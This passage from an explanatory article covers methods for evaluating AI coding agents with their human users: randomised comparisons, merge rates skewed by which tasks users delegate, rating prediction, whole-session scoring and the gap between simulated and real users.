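| Time repairing | 40 × 60 = 2,400 minutes | 35 × 30 = 1,050 minutes |
| Engineer's total time | 3,400 minutes | 2,170 minutes |

The engineer gets 100 working patches from either agent, but spends 57 hours with agent A and 36 with agent B. Either of B's advantages alone would still save time over A. The engineer would spend about 54 hours if B's patches took an hour to repair, and about 42 if B never asked questions.

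A benchmark without a user can't reward an agent for asking a good question, because nobody is there to answer it. Tests also give a short patch and a bloated one the same score if both pass. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* shows that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the reference patches, even when agents solve most of the tasks.

### Four ways to evaluate the pair

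| Method | Cost | Realism | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison with real users | Low per task, but it takes many users and weeks of waiting | High | High, because users and tasks vary and few people leave ratings |
| Field measures, such as approval and merge rates | Very low, because the logs already exist | High | Low with many tasks, but the choice of tasks can bias the result |
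| Controlled study with recruited developers | High, because the team pays people by the hour | Medium to high | High, because few people take part |
| Simulated users | Mostly model fees | Uncertain | Low with repeated runs, but the simulator may favour one agent |

A randomised comparison gives the most trustworthy answer, but it can be slow. About 8% of the tasks engineers gave HULA led to merged code. By the usual power calculation, detecting a rise to 10% would take about 3,200 tasks for each of the two versions. Engineers tried HULA on 663 tasks in two months, so at that pace the comparison would take more than a year and a half.

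Controlled studies let researchers decide who does which task and how, but they can be expensive. METR (2026) paid 57 open-source developers $50 an hour to work on more than 800 of their own tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. If tasks averaged two hours, which is a guess, the wages alone came to about $80,000. Among the newly recruited developers, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 4%, but the confidence interval ran from 15% less time to 9% more.

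Researchers can also define what the person is allowed to do. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate professional software such as AutoCAD, has two settings. In one, an expert watches and takes over when the agent goes wrong. In the other, the expert helps only when the agent asks. Agents rarely asked when they were uncertain. Running a coding agent in both settings would show how much of its success depends on having an expert watch.

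### When users choose the tasks

Field measures are cheap, but users decide which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the agent improves. For example, if a new version is better at both easy and hard tasks, engineers may start trusting it with more of the hard ones.

| | Easy tasks merged | Hard tasks merged | Overall merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74% |
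| New version | 36 of 40 (90%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 60% |

The merge rate falls by 14 points even though the agent has improved on every kind of task. The merge rate can also rise without any improvement in the agent, if engineers learn what it does badly and stop asking for it. The effect is probably common, because GitHub studies cited in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that projects were less likely to accept agents' pull requests for complex tasks.

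Comparing the agent's versions separately on easy and hard tasks would solve the problem in this example, but real tasks don't come with reliable difficulty labels. A better solution is to choose the version at random after the engineer submits a task. Both versions then get the same mix of tasks on average, whatever engineers have learned to delegate.

Randomisation doesn't help if people withhold tasks from the study. In METR's experiment, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit. This should be less of a problem when comparing two agent versions, since nobody has to work without an agent.

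### Combining ratings with predictions

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) ran randomised comparisons on a web platform built around OpenHands, with data from more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. Users could rate the agent from one to five stars each time it stopped working, but they rated only about 5% of sessions (1,747).

To use the other sessions, the researchers trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features, such as the user's tone, the number of messages and whether the agent pushed code to the repository. They then used prediction-powered inference, the correction described earlier for LLM judges, to combine the predictions with the real ratings.

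| Change to the agent | Effect on user satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +5.9% |
| GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4 | −7.8% |
| Showing users the agent's task list | +3.1% |
| Summarising old steps after 80 steps instead of 120 | No clear loss, at an estimated saving of half a cent per step |

Adding the predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by an average of 39.5%. For the first comparison in the table, the interval was −4.0% to +11.8% without the predictions and +2.0% to +8.1% with them, which made the gain significant.

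That narrowing is suspiciously large. With plenty of unrated sessions, the standard formula is

new width / old width = √(1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The best model's correlation was 0.29, which should narrow an interval by about 4%. Narrowing it by 40% would take a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model had learned from some of the same ratings it was later used to correct, so its predictions looked better than they would on new sessions. A team that copies the method should train the model on separate ratings and expect a much smaller gain.

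The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike. The only sizeable difference Chen and colleagues found between them was that people who left ratings had sent more messages. That is fairly reassuring, but people who gave up in disgust after one message may be missing from the ratings.

The researchers then compared the ratings with seven benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of them, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching kinds of task. The two measures differed most on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark and 17.9% behind in the ratings.

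The comparison by task type is weaker evidence than the overall preference for Claude, because some of the groups may have had only about 35 ratings. With 150 ratings per version, the margin of error without predictions was about eight points, so with 35 it would be about 16. Only two of the seven differences between GPT-5 and Claude are larger than that. The paper also reports a negative correlation of −0.18 between the benchmark and rating differences, but the seven pairs it lists give about +0.3. With so few pairs, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The ratings do show that a model can lead on most benchmarks and still please users less.

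### Scoring whole sessions

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) score the whole session, including the agent's messages, tool calls and mistakes. They work for Explyt, which sells a coding assistant, and they run the benchmark overnight to catch faults in new versions of the assistant. The benchmark has 16 Java scenarios, based partly on interviews with programmers about their recent work. A language model plays the user twice in each scenario, once as a relaxed user who offers little help and once as an irritable one, making 32 sessions.

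An LLM judge gives each session five scores that cover the end result, following instructions, avoiding pitfalls, pleasantness and use of tools. Where possible, fixed checks also verify the outcome, for example by running tests or confirming that the agent changed only permitted files. The overall index is the plain average of the five judge scores and the share of sessions that pass the fixed checks.

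Scoring whole sessions can change the ranking considerably. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed the fixed checks in 90.6% of sessions, the highest share of any system, but came fifth overall, with a low score for its use of tools. Explyt's own assistant with Opus 4.7 passed 81.2% and came first overall. The written reviews can also explain a misleading score. Kimi K2.6 came last, and according to the reviews of its sessions, most of the trouble came from badly formatted tool calls, which the researchers attribute to a fault at the service supplying the model.

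The researchers ran one mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times to measure how much the index varied. The index averaged 67.3 with a standard deviation of 0.94. The fixed checks contributed 60.5% of the variance, the pitfalls score 18.1%, and the end-result score 16.2%. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, 15 passed the checks every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed on some runs but not others.

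A fixed check gives the same result for the same code, so that 60.5% came from differences between sessions, not from the judge. The agent, and perhaps the simulated user, behaved differently each time. Differences between sessions also account for some of the remaining 39.5%, because even a perfectly consistent judge would score a good session and a bad one differently.

The judge scores made the index steadier. The pass counts imply that the pass rate alone would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about six points, because half the combinations could either pass or fail. Averaging the pass rate with five less variable scores reduced the index's standard deviation to about one point.

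This is a good reason to doubt that HULA's judge caused all the fluctuation the team saw. If the team reran the agent before each scoring, the agent's own variation would have affected the judge's scores. A team can separate the two sources of variation by scoring the same stored patches several times, then running the agent again and scoring the new patches. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of one point for the stored patches and two for the new ones. The agent then accounts for three quarters of the variance (2² − 1² = 3, out of 4), and replacing the judge would help very little.

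AgentLens doesn't show that its judge is right, however, because it was compared with human reviewers only informally and on a small scale. When GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each judged sessions by the same two models, they picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge favoured its own model family, and in 5% each favoured the other's. Pleasantness, the most subjective score, accounted for more of these disagreements than any other score. Running the 32 sessions with Opus 4.7 can also cost more than $100, so repeating them for every small change would get expensive.

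### How closely simulated users match real ones

The most direct comparison of simulated users with people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 user simulators work with the same agent on 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite, gave more details at once and rarely got angry. Asking one simulator to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall.

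Teams can't correct for the error that simulated users introduce by subtracting a constant. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users overstated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user.

One approach for coding agents is to simulate real users based on recordings of them. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses a model to infer what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. The simulated user then complains about an early commit only if the new agent makes one, whereas replaying the recorded messages would include the complaint even if the agent hadn't committed anything.

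Another model compared simulated replies with the real ones from 89 recorded sessions and rated their similarity at 53 out of 100, or 45 over three replies in a row. The researchers also replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them won 66% of the comparisons, where chance would give 50%. With three other simulators, it won 51% to 56%, which chance could explain. Sixteen developers who saw simulations of themselves said that 49% of the replies sounded like them and 38% partly did.

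Simulated users can also be too easily satisfied. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from recorded coding sessions, the simulator kept to the original requests about equally well for six of seven models, scoring 0.70 to 0.72. But when Kim and colleagues tested that simulator, they found that in 96% of replays it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. A simulator that is equally passive with every agent is consistent, but it won't show which agent needs more correction.

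*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user had asked for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files and another only wrote instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the real user had only described what was going wrong on the screen, while the simulated user named the faulty function call and told the agent how to fix it, which is enough help to make an agent look better than it is.

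The researchers then planted ten kinds of fault in a simulator, such as approving broken work. Four existing methods for checking simulators caught at most six of the ten, and none caught a simulator told to favour one agent. That fault is the most dangerous one when comparing versions, for the same reason that a biased judge is dangerous. Even the best of six simulators ranked six of the 36 possible pairs of agents differently from real users. Two versions of one agent would usually be harder to tell apart than those pairs.

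Simulated users are still useful for trying many designs cheaply before testing the best ones on people. They may also help show which agent suits which way of working. In SWE-WhatIf, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models when the opening request was detailed, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first when it was brief. Each group had only about 30 tasks, each run once, so the rankings are uncertain. Still, the best agent for detailed requests may not be the best one for a team whose engineers write one-line Jira tasks.

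### Measures for the pair

| Measure | How to count it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted work per hour of human attention | Merged changes divided by the time people spend describing tasks, answering questions, reviewing and repairing | Careless review, and tasks split into smaller pieces |
| Corrections needed | Times a person sends the work back or edits it before merging | Users who give up, and faults nobody notices |
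| Faults that escape review | Serious faults that an independent check finds in a random sample of merged changes | Faults the check also misses, and good work that a strict reviewer rejected |

Accepted work per hour is the measure closest to what a company wants, but careless review raises it. In the earlier example, agent A's engineer finishes about 1.8 patches per hour. If the engineer overlooks half of the wrong patches, the repairs take only 1,200 minutes and the rate rises to 2.7, but 20 of the 100 merged patches are faulty. Human attention is also hard to measure. Some of METR's developers struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while the agent was running.

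Counting corrections is easier, but a low count can mean opposite things. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages than those with Claude Sonnet 4, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users had given up. In SWE-WhatIf, fewer messages raise an agent's score:

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

Suppose the real user sent five messages after the opening request. An agent that meets every goal but needs seven messages scores 1 × 6/8, or 0.75. One that meets 80% of the goals with three messages scores 0.8 × 6/4, or 1.2. The second agent scores higher even though it leaves a fifth of the goals unmet, and the user may not prefer that result. A useful question lowers the score as much as a mistake does, so a team should record the user's answers to questions separately from corrections.

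The third measure is needed to check the other two, because reviewers miss many faults. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* proposes a related measure, the share of an agent's outputs that people judge correctly. When most patches are sound, that share can be high even if reviewers miss every faulty patch, just as a judge that misses every violation can still have 98% agreement. A team should therefore count wrongly approved and wrongly rejected patches separately.

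A team like HULA's could collect all three measures in one randomised comparison. It would randomly assign a version of the agent after the engineer submits each task, then log the engineer's time and corrections. Other engineers would inspect an equal number of merged patches from each version without knowing which version produced them. The team should also count abandoned tasks, because an agent can appear to need few corrections when engineers stop using it partway through.
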